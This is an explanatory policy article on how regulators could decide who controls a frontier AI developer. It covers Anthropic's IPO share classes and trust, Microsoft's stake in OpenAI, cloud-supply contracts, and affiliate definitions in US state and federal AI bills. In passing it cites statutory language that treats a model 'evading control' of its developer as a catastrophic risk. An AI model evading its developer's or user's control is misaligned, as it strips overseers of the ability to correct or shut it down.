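# How regulators can determine who controls a frontier AI developer

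## What it means to control an AI developer, and why the signs conflict

Anthropic is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors, while the seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Amazon and Google, which have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sell it computing power, hold non-voting stock, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

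A regulator could plausibly argue that the trust, the founders, or a supplier the company cannot easily replace is in control, so it needs a definition of control to choose among them. Control of a company is the ability to determine its important decisions. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives examples of such decisions in its December 2025 merger guidance: the company's objectives, budget and business plan, major investments, and choice of senior managers. For an AI developer, it makes sense to add which models to train and when to release them.

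A party can have control without using it. A trust that has never removed a director still has the power to do so, and the CMA does not require proof that a party has used its power, even at the lowest level of control it investigates. But power on paper can be weaker in practice, so lawyers distinguish formal control, which rests on votes and other rights in the governing documents, from de facto control, which is the practical ability to determine policy without a majority of the votes.

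### Ownership, influence and the power to block

An economic share, meaning a claim on a company's profits or value, does not always show who controls an AI developer. In most companies the same share carries both a claim on profits and a vote, so people tend to treat the largest owner as the controller, but OpenAI and Anthropic separate the two. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and was its largest investor, yet had no right to appoint a director. Groza and Oudin's *Big Tech-Small AI Partnerships* puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI's profit-making arm at 49% and notes that for years it came with no governance rights. At Anthropic, the special shares that give the trust and the founders their power carry no claim on profits.

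Influence is hard to tell apart from control, because a party with a lot of influence usually gets what it wants. Disagreements between that party and the developer are useful evidence, since a controller could overrule the developer. The CMA found that Microsoft could put considerable pressure on OpenAI, but OpenAI had still brought in new investors, found other sources of computing power and made deals with third parties in ways that did not suit Microsoft.

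Negative control is the power to block decisions. An investor who can veto a budget cannot write one, but enough vetoes leave the company with only the options the investor likes. Some legal tests therefore treat a veto over strategy as control. They usually disregard ordinary protections for minority investors, such as a right to refuse new shares that would shrink the investor's stake, because these protect the value of the investment without giving the investor power over how the business is run.

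### The scale from passive investment to majority control

These differences are mostly of degree, and UK merger law has the most convenient scale for them. The lowest level is passive investment, where the investor puts in money and has the usual protections but otherwise stays uninvolved. The next level is material influence, the ability to materially affect a company's policy without being able to determine it. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes in a UK company can generally reach this level, because that is enough to block the special resolutions required for the company's most serious changes. A board seat or a commercial agreement can also give this level of influence.

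The next level is de facto control, where a shareholder has less than half the votes but still wins because many others don't vote. Suppose one shareholder has 35% of the votes and the rest belong to thousands of people who seldom take part. If holders of 60% of the votes attend a meeting, that shareholder casts 35 of the 60, or about 58%, and wins every ordinary vote. French company law presumes control once the largest shareholder has at least 40% of the votes, as Groza and Oudin note. The highest level is majority control, also called legal control, which Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes as generally more than 50% of the voting rights.

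Only the highest level of control has a decisive numerical threshold. The CMA concedes that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, and it placed Microsoft at the high end of material influence. The British government now wants to confine the CMA's discretion to a closed list of factors, according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*. Such a list would make outcomes easier to predict but could omit a source of power that nobody foresaw when drafting it.

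The scale also describes one party at a time. Anthropic's trust and its founders each have decisive votes on different questions, so a regulator has to place each on the scale separately, and may have to do so again for each type of decision.

### The channels of power

Much of the evidence about who controls a developer comes from its share classes, its corporate form and its supply contracts. A share class is a group of shares with its own rights. A company can issue several classes to sell a claim on its profits to one group and give the votes to another.

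A public benefit corporation can earn profits for its shareholders, but its directors must also weigh the interests of the people it affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. This legal form is weak evidence about control because it doesn't determine who appoints the directors, only what they must consider.

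A cloud supply contract is a long-term agreement to rent chips and data-centre capacity, known as compute, from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Some of this is ordinary purchasing, but the US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes contracts that cover much more than price and quantity. It draws on internal documents that FTC staff obtained about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Depending on the partnership, the terms included commitments to spend fixed sums, exclusivity, and a right for the supplier to be consulted or notified in advance about important decisions. One arrangement in effect prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it was available on the supplier's cloud, which limited a decision that an outsider would expect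 the developer's management to make alone.

Power over a developer can travel through at least seven channels:

| Channel | How it could move a decision |
|---|---|
| Votes | A majority holder approves a merger that every other shareholder opposes. |
| Board appointments | A party that picks most directors replaces them until the board appoints the chief executive it wants. |
| Vetoes | An investor refuses consent to a new share issue, and the expansion it would have paid for stops. |
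| Finance | A funder makes its next payment conditional on a change of strategy. |
| Compute | A supplier delivers chips late, and the developer postpones a training run or a product. |
| Intellectual-property licences | A company with exclusive rights to the technology refuses to let the developer work with a competitor. |
| Founders and staff | Key researchers threaten to leave together unless the board changes course. |

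Votes, appointments and vetoes are written down, so a regulator can check them quickly. Pressure through money, compute or people shows up in emails and negotiations, which is why the CMA reviewed both companies' internal documents in the Microsoft case. Dependence alone is weak evidence of control, because most businesses depend on somebody. The CMA also requires that the dependence let the other party influence the company's strategic commercial decisions.

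Different channels of influence can also combine to give control. In the merger case Sollac/BAMESA, the European Commission found that a shareholder with only 30% of the capital had control because it supplied key inputs and was a major force in the industry. Neither the stake nor the supply relationship looks sufficient by itself. Groza and Oudin cite the case as an example of something close to economic dependence.

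Different channels of control can conflict, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023. On 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that governed the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. Two days later Microsoft said that it had hired him. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him there, and by the evening of 21 November the company had announced his return and a largely new board. The old board had formal control the whole time but could not keep Altman out. The CMA examined the episode and judged that Microsoft had influenced the outcome but had not driven it, since OpenAI's own executives and staff had pushed for the same result.

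### Why frontier developers differ from ordinary companies

In an ordinary company, the signs of control tend to point to the same party. Whoever owns most of the shares collects most of the profits, picks the board, and can change suppliers if the current one becomes difficult. Four features of frontier developers make these signs conflict.

The signs of control conflict partly because frontier AI developers need so much money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a narrower figure of $417 billion for future compute and infrastructure leases. Founders who raised sums like these by selling ordinary voting shares would soon be outvoted, so they have a strong reason to sell shares without votes or keep a special class of shares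 for themselves. The size of an investment is then a poor guide to the investor's formal power, and it may be a poor guide to informal power too. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic still has $131 billion on hand, which should reduce its need to please the next investor, although its compute commitments are about six times that amount.

Few companies can supply compute on this scale, and the large ones tend to invest in the developers and also build competing models. Some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue. According to publicly reported figures that the FTC collected, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by early 2025, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Google is therefore an owner, a supplier and a rival of Anthropic, and each role gives it a different interest in what Anthropic decides.

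Cloud providers and AI developers depend on each other. A provider that has built data centres for one very large customer has reason to keep that customer happy, and the CMA recognised OpenAI's potential importance as a buyer of compute. But developers are probably more exposed. According to the FTC, one cloud provider wrote in internal documents that it could resell the capacity or use it in-house if its partner ran out of money, whereas developers in late 2023 reported waiting several months for chips.

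Some AI developers have deliberately adopted unusual charters that make control harder to determine. Anthropic set up its trust to help ensure that the company balances profit against its public mission. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge and capped what investors could earn. These designs give formal power to people with little or no money at stake, but they tend to have exceptions. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

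The designs also change. OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. According to *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026), Microsoft disclosed a stake of roughly 27% and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new compute. Microsoft's ownership therefore became clearer while its control over OpenAI's compute supply weakened.

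Finally, people with the necessary expertise are scarce. In a document that the FTC quotes, one company wrote that "only a few groups in the world" understood a method needed for training large language models. If enough of those people leave, the shareholders still own the company, but it can no longer do what they bought it for. In a licence-and-hire deal, a company licenses a developer's technology and recruits its key staff without buying a majority of its shares, as Microsoft did with Inflection in March 2024. The CMA considered that the core team and its know-how, together with the licences, were enough to count as a business.

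### Three bodies of law, built for different problems

Merger law was designed to stop deals that weaken competition, so regulators look for control to determine when two businesses have stopped acting independently. Foreign-investment screening was designed to protect national security, so reviewers consider what a foreign party could do with its power over a company or its access to sensitive technology. Bank regulators examine who controls a bank because legislators wanted to keep banks separate from commercial businesses and make bank owners answerable to supervisors. Banking law is a useful model for AI developers because bank regulators have spent decades working out when a minority investor has too much say.

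Rules with different purposes give different answers about the same facts. Anthropic's filing already calls it a "controlled company", but this is a Nasdaq category that determines which of the exchange's governance rules apply. Groza and Oudin explain that EU merger law applies to a deal only after a finding of control, while the main US merger statute, the Clayton Act, can apply to a purchase of shares or assets without one.

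Vaithyanathan counts eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies that competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, and nearly all of them fell outside merger law. She sees a gap in the law but accepts that a test broad enough to close it would also catch ordinary investment. Her figures are equally consistent with the authorities being right that nobody had acquired control. They also don't settle the question for a security reviewer. The FTC found that cloud partners had gained access to the specifications and development methods of leading models, and a foreign investor with the same access would concern a security reviewer even if it had no say in the developer's commercial policy.

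## Deciding what the finding of control is for

A regulator has to settle the purpose of its finding before it collects evidence, because rules with different purposes give different answers about who controls a developer. It has to state which decisions someone must have power over to count as the controller, and what will happen to the developer or the controller after the finding.

A safety regulator might want to know whether Amazon could stop Anthropic from releasing a model, because Amazon would then share responsibility for the release. A regulator applying a size threshold might want to know whether Amazon has so much power over Anthropic that the two should count as a single group. A contract that let Amazon delay a release would be strong evidence of shared responsibility but weak evidence that the two companies are one group.

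### Which decisions count

The established tests cover different decisions. UK and EU merger law covers commercial policy, such as budgets, products and investments. US foreign-investment screening uses a list of important corporate matters, including the sale of the company's main assets and the handling of its confidential technical information. US banking law covers a bank's "management or policies", a broad phrase that leaves much to the supervisor's judgement.

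None of these tests covers the release of a dangerous model, so a safety regulator needs its own list of decisions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, is a good start. The text dated July would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each developer would have to explain how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, how it responds to safety incidents, and how it protects its model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with a copy could use to run the model. A party that can determine those decisions controls what matters for safety, regardless of its influence over prices or budgets.

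The commercial list and the safety list will often lead to the same party, because a board that picks the chief executive has power over both. They lead to different parties when the power comes from a contract. The release restriction that the FTC found in one cloud partnership gave the supplier some power over the timing of releases but none over the developer's budget. An investor with a veto over the annual budget can restrict the safety team's funding but cannot order a release.

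### What the state laws and the EU AI Act leave open

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) already makes a developer's duties depend on who controls it. The Act covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. But Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the duties apply only to "large" developers. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

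An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. The Act does not define control. It does not specify what percentage of votes is enough, whether a supply contract can count, or which decisions a person must have power over to control the developer. The date on which control is tested is also unclear. If a large company buys a developer in December, a regulator could argue that the company's revenue for the whole year counts, or that it does not.

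The wording is standard in American securities law, where the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405 defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. A California court might well adopt that definition, though SB 53 does not require it to. If it did, a cloud contract that gave the supplier enough power over the developer could make the supplier an affiliate. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the Act's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, but it cannot make the changes itself.

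New York's RAISE Act originally depended much less on control. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version covered developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, regardless of their investors' revenue. The amended Act instead uses California's $500 million revenue test, which includes affiliates, so whether a developer is covered can now depend on who controls it.

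New York is better placed than California to answer this question. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking authority to a new state office. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, that office is within the Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with disputes about control. The office could try to settle the question by publishing a definition. Other states may end up with the same gap, since a bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats California's wording.

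The EU AI Act mostly avoids the question of who controls a developer by attaching duties to whoever puts a model on the market. Its "provider" is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". An investor with 90% of a developer's shares is not the provider if the developer sells the model under its own name. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models add that a company modifying somebody else's model generally becomes a provider too if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original, even if the company has no connection with the original developer's shareholders.

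The European approach leaves two points unclear. An investor that pays a developer to train a model and then sells the model under its own brand looks like a provider, but the definition does not specify how much direction the investor must have given for the model to count as one it "has developed". Control could also affect the size of a fine. The Act caps fines on these providers at 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the article on fines does not specify whether a parent company's turnover counts.

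### The federal bills

Congress is considering three serious proposals on frontier AI but has enacted none. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate but not control, and the definition it gives is faulty. An entity qualifies if it controls another "through an intermediary", or if the same intermediary links the two in one of the other ways listed. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that holds the developer's shares directly, the most obvious kind of affiliate. This is probably a drafting slip, and California's wording, "directly or indirectly", would fix it.

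Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her revision with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and mentions no test for control in any of the three. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't mention one either. Both focus on what the government could require.

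Those powers would work badly without a rule on affiliates. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal testing body limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or the inputs the developer uses to build models. A developer could avoid a limit on inputs by having an investor's subsidiary do some of the training, unless the limit covered the whole group. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and a developer that was refused approval might try again through a sister company.

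A draft federal statute by Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, already contains a usable definition. Under it, a party controls a company if it holds at least a quarter of the votes, can choose most of the board, or otherwise has a "controlling influence". The structure closely follows US banking law. The first two tests are easy to check, but developers could not predict how the third applied without years of decisions or detailed regulations.

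Ball's definition would identify the trust as controlling Anthropic because it can elect directors. It might also identify the co-founders, if a regulator treated their votes as one holding. It would cover Amazon and Google, whose stock carries no votes, only if they had a "controlling influence". None of this would affect whether Anthropic meets a $500 million revenue threshold, because its own revenue is far above that. The affiliate rules matter most for a young developer with a lot of compute and few customers.

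### A worked example

Suppose a developer called Alder has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and had revenue of $180 million last year. Its founders hold 60% of the votes. Birch, a technology company with annual revenue of $40 billion, holds 30% and rents Alder its chips. Over the past three years, Alder has earned $300 million and spent $3 billion on AI development, while Birch has earned $115 billion and spent $30 billion.

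By itself, Alder falls below the threshold in California and New York. Under the July FRONTIER Act it would count as large, because it passes $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would count as "very large", and independent organisations licensed by the government would also assess them.

| Birch's power over Alder | Revenue that counts in California and New York | Size under the July FRONTIER Act |
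|---|---|---|
| Material influence: 30% of the votes, with the founders holding 60% | $180 million, below the threshold | Large |
| Control: Birch buys out some of the founders and holds 55% | $40.18 billion, above the threshold | Very large, if Birch holds its shares through an intermediary or a court corrects the wording |
| 30% of the votes, under Ball's definition of control | $40.18 billion, above the threshold | Very large |

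With 30% of the votes, Birch would probably have material influence over Alder under the CMA's test. But the founders can outvote Birch, so it cannot direct Alder's policies, and the two companies are not affiliates under the ordinary American meaning of control. Alder's legal position is therefore the same as before Birch invested, even if Birch paid for the whole training run. If a legislature adopted Ball's 25% rule, the same shares would take Alder over the threshold, and no one would have to examine how much influence Birch really had.

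Whether the outcome under material influence is a flaw depends on why the revenue threshold exists. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as aimed at developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". If the threshold is meant to identify developers that can afford to comply, it makes sense to ignore Birch's $40 billion, since Alder cannot spend that money unless Birch agrees. If it is meant to reflect how dangerous a developer's models could be, revenue is a poor measure whether or not Birch's is included, and compute is a better one. The stronger reason for counting affiliates is to stop a large company from putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with almost no revenue. That requires a test that counts real parent companies but not minority investors.

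A finding that Birch controls Alder would put the extra duties on Alder. Birch would take on none of them under these size thresholds unless it trained frontier models itself.

### Controlling the company and controlling the model

AI statutes also use the word "control" to mean control over a model. The July FRONTIER Act defines affiliates by control between companies, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user. Cooley notes similar language about models in the amended RAISE Act.

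Control of a deployed model is the ability to change it, restrict its use or shut it down, and several parties may share it. A developer can retrain the model, the cloud company can turn off the machines, and the customer chooses the tasks. Control of the company usually brings some control of its models, because a controller can give the developer instructions. But a developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its control over the copies, although its shareholders keep the same power over the company. A party can also control a model without controlling its developer. For example, a cloud company that could switch off every copy of a model might have no say in who sits on the developer's board.

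A 2026 court case about Anthropic shows how easily the two can be confused. Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

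That argument concerns what Anthropic can do to Claude. It would hold whether the trust, the founders or Amazon controlled Anthropic, so the ruling is no evidence about which of them does. But the ruling gives a security reviewer a reason to find out, because whoever can direct the company can also direct how it changes a model that the armed forces use. The reviewer would have to establish that the developer can still alter the model after delivery and that the party in question can make the developer do so. If the military ran its own copy and Anthropic could not update it, even a majority owner would have little power over that copy beyond what the company had built into it.

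Regulators should be careful about relying on the appeals court's decision. It still stood as of mid-November, but Anthropic had asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In August a federal court in California had also found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

### What a wrong finding costs

A regulator can make two mistakes: naming a party that does not have control, or missing one that does. Suppose the first mistake does harm F, the second does harm M, and p is the probability that the party has control. Naming the party has an expected harm of (1 − p)F and leaving it out has an expected harm of pM, so naming it is the less harmful choice whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%. If missing a controller is nine times as harmful, the cut-off falls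 to 10%. Regulators rarely have real figures for F and M, and the law normally fixes how sure they must be. But the relative harm of the two mistakes depends on what the finding is for, so one definition of control is unlikely to suit every purpose.

A fairly low threshold for finding control is reasonable when the finding only opens a review. If the authority wrongly names a controller, the parties face some months of delay and legal fees before it can clear the deal. That can still hurt a developer that needs the money for its next training run. But missing a controller may be worse, because two businesses that have merged their staff and technology are hard to separate later.

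Liability calls for a higher threshold for finding control. If a court makes an investor pay for harm that it had no power to prevent, other investors will avoid anything that looks like control, possibly including useful rights such as a veto over unsafe releases. If a court instead fails to hold liable a party that pushed for a reckless release, that party keeps its profits while the developer, which may not have enough money, faces the claims alone. Linking liability to power over the decision that caused the harm would reduce both risks. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. SB 53 creates no liability of this kind, so a finding of control under it has milder consequences.

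The state laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. If a regulator wrongly treats Alder as large, Alder has to write and follow a safety framework, with penalties in California of up to $1 million per violation. In New York it would also have to pay assessments that fund the oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. These are real costs for a company with $180 million in revenue, but they are small next to the harms the laws are meant to prevent, which start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A supervisor can therefore justify a broader reading of control than a court can when deciding who should pay damages.

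The balance changes again when a supervisor can halt a model, as the Commerce Secretary could under the SAFE AI Act. Halting the wrong company's product could cost that company far more than having to produce a safety framework, and an order to an investor with no power over releases would leave the dangerous model running. For an emergency order, the regulator needs to know who can withdraw the model that day. This may be the developer's engineers or its cloud supplier, even if neither controls the company.

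## Reading the share classes, board rights and vetoes

Once a regulator knows which decisions matter, it can look for who has a written right to make or block them. Shareholders usually elect a company's directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive and approve the largest decisions, so most formal control passes through the board. The rules are usually spread across several documents: the charter creates the share classes and sets their voting rights, the bylaws cover meetings and procedure, and private contracts often give investors further rights.

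Five questions cover most of what a regulator needs from these documents:

1. What classes of stock exist, who holds each one, and what can its holders vote on?
2. Who elects each director, and who can remove that director?
3. Who can change those rules, and how large a vote do they need?
4. Which decisions need the consent of a particular investor, director or outside body?
5. What events would shift any of these powers, such as a sale of shares or a founder's departure?

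Regulators should pay particular attention to who can amend the charter. A shareholder who can amend it alone can take away everyone else's right to elect directors, so a right that looks permanent may last only as long as that shareholder allows it.

The documents can run to thousands of pages. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) counted 33 exhibits to Anthropic's filing, including five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and the agreements behind the trust and the founders' voting company. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, as US securities rules allow for confidential terms that are not material. A regulator with the power to demand documents should ask for the full versions, because a term that looks unimportant to an investor, such as a right to be consulted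 about a new model, could matter to the question of control.

### Developers with simpler structures

Formal control is easier to find at developers that belong to a larger company or whose founders have kept most of the votes. The holdings in this table are approximate and mostly date from 2025.

| Developer | Owner | Who has the most votes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of it | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, through shares with ten votes each | Whether the two vote together, since neither has a majority alone |
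| Meta | Public shareholders own most of the stock | Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the stock | What happens to his ten-vote shares if he sells them or dies |
| xAI | SpaceX, since February 2026 | Elon Musk has a majority of SpaceX's votes | Whether xAI's earlier investors kept any special rights |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds most of it, partly through other companies | Liang | Whether a Chinese state body has a special share or board seat, as at some Chinese internet companies |

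Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger groups, so their own directors and managers are weak evidence of who controls them. A parent company can replace those people, so the regulator has to trace voting rights up to the company at the top.

### Why 50.1% of the votes is enough

At Anthropic, the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the holders of Class A stock, the kind sold to the public, have the other 49.9%. If the founders' company votes for a merger and every Class A holder votes against it, the merger passes. On an ordinary majority vote, the founders' company therefore has as much power as it would with 100% of the votes.

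A party's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. If three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, any two of them make a majority, so the one with 2% has as much power as either of the others. If one of the large holders then buys the 2%, it can win every majority vote alone.

A founder's majority normally shrinks as the company sells more shares. Anthropic prevented this by fixing the founders' percentage of the votes instead of their number of votes. If the Class A shares carry A votes, the founders' single Class F share must carry F votes such that F/(F + A) = 0.501, so F is about 1.004A. With 10 billion Class A shares outstanding, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 20.08 billion votes, and the founders would still have 50.1%.

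With this majority, the founders alone could block a decision that requires two-thirds of the votes. To pass one, they would need another 16.6 percentage points, which is a third of all the Class A votes.

The other limit is that the founders' 50.1% counts only in votes where Class F takes part. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, so it alone votes on the seats reserved for that class. On a board of seven where the trust fills four seats, the founders could fill only the other three, even with 99% of the general votes. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, rightly warns against adding the founders' and the trust's voting powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

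### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic described its share classes in the filing of 26 October 2026. Lichtenberg and Rijo add details of how some of them can end or change.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | Its holders would have the whole general vote if Class F ended |
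| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No | Employees who join a competitor lose the stock |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No | It ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained members for 90 days |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A | It generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
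| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No | It has no expiry date |

These arrangements should now be in force, because the offering has closed and the filing had scheduled the Class F share for issue immediately before completion. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion. The buyers own part of the company, but even voting together they could not defeat the founders on an ordinary vote.

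#### The directors and the people who choose them

The best account of the board is *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong from just before the offering. It describes seven seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had left the fourth empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

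That vacancy left three directors on each side, so the trust no longer had a working majority. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break most ties, so he could have decided a dispute between the trust's directors and the others. A regulator should count the directors who can actually vote as well as the seats the trust is entitled to fill, because the trust can lose its majority simply by being slow to fill a seat.

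The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, according to loops. In October four of the five trustee seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Four trustees can tie, so a regulator should find out how the trust breaks ties.

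The trustees' power is also narrower than their majority suggests. Popular AI notes that, according to the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot order Anthropic to delay a model, though they can replace directors who refuse to delay it. According to loops, the trust also has a right to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This notice is not a veto, but it gives the trust time to press its directors to object.

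#### The founders' company

Seven founders jointly control the Class F share, and none controls it alone. Besides Dario and Daniela Amodei, Popular AI lists Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown as members. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, an eighth person whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not a member. A regulator should therefore work from the company's list of members rather than from job titles or press coverage.

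While all seven founders remain, four of them can decide how to vote the share. If no majority agrees, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes would split the same way, and the proposal would pass with 60% overall.

The same rule concentrates power as founders leave. If only three remained, two of them would be a majority and could direct 50.1% of the general vote. If the two Amodeis, who are siblings, were among the three, they could together win every ordinary vote. The regulator would have to change its finding even though nobody had bought or sold a share.

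Dario Amodei also has votes that a list of shareholders might not show. In the exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Amodei vote shares belonging to charities. The founders already win ordinary votes without these proxies, but the proxies could matter if a decision required a two-thirds majority or if Class F ended.

#### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

The founders probably cannot remove the trust's powers by themselves. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, a change to the charter normally starts with the board, and the trust elects most of the board. Holders of a class of stock also generally get a separate vote on any change that would harm the class's special rights. In the charter in force before the offering, loops found a way to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares, but it required the trust's consent.

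Anthropic's early design let a supermajority of stockholders bypass the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the arrangement's legal designers, describes this safeguard for stockholders and how the required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust arrangement. loops found no such power in the charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was private until Anthropic filed it with the prospectus.

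Mowshowitz sees founders and employees as holding joint power in the new structure, which presumably depends on the employees' Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported before the filing that this stock would give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI says it gives them a vote on specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right, neither the founders nor the employees can overrule the trust alone, and the employees are a check on the founders as well as on the trustees.

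A regulator would need the charter and the trust agreement to find out how large the employees' vote has to be and what it can do. If the vote can only replace one director, the trust would still control the board. If it can end the trust's right to elect directors, the trust would keep its majority only while the founders or enough of the staff support it. The trust would still have formal control, because it could use its votes until somebody took them away, but that control would be much less secure than the Class T share suggests.

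#### What happens when the founders leave

Once Class F ends, Class A holders will decide everything that goes to a general vote, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. The trust will still elect most of the board, and Mowshowitz concludes that it will then run Anthropic. This is a fair description of control over the board, but outside shareholders would gain the power to vote down a merger. The regulator should also check whether the founders and employees will keep their power to overrule the trust, because the trust would be much harder to remove if that power lapsed with Class F.

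Rough figures show how much the founders' power depends on the one share. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares. That is about 5% of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in all. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion together, about a tenth of the company. If the fund, Amazon and Google hold a third of the company in non-voting stock, the founders have around 15% of the Class A votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them together with about 3% of the Class A votes, but they would still win every ordinary vote while Class F lasted.

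#### The partners' non-voting stakes

Amazon and Google have much larger economic stakes than the founders. Before the final price was known, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock after the offering and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The real figures are probably slightly lower, because Anthropic sold more shares than the projection assumed. Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, which is hard to reconcile with 14.7% unless shares are counted differently for the cap. A regulator should ask for the calculation before relying on either number.

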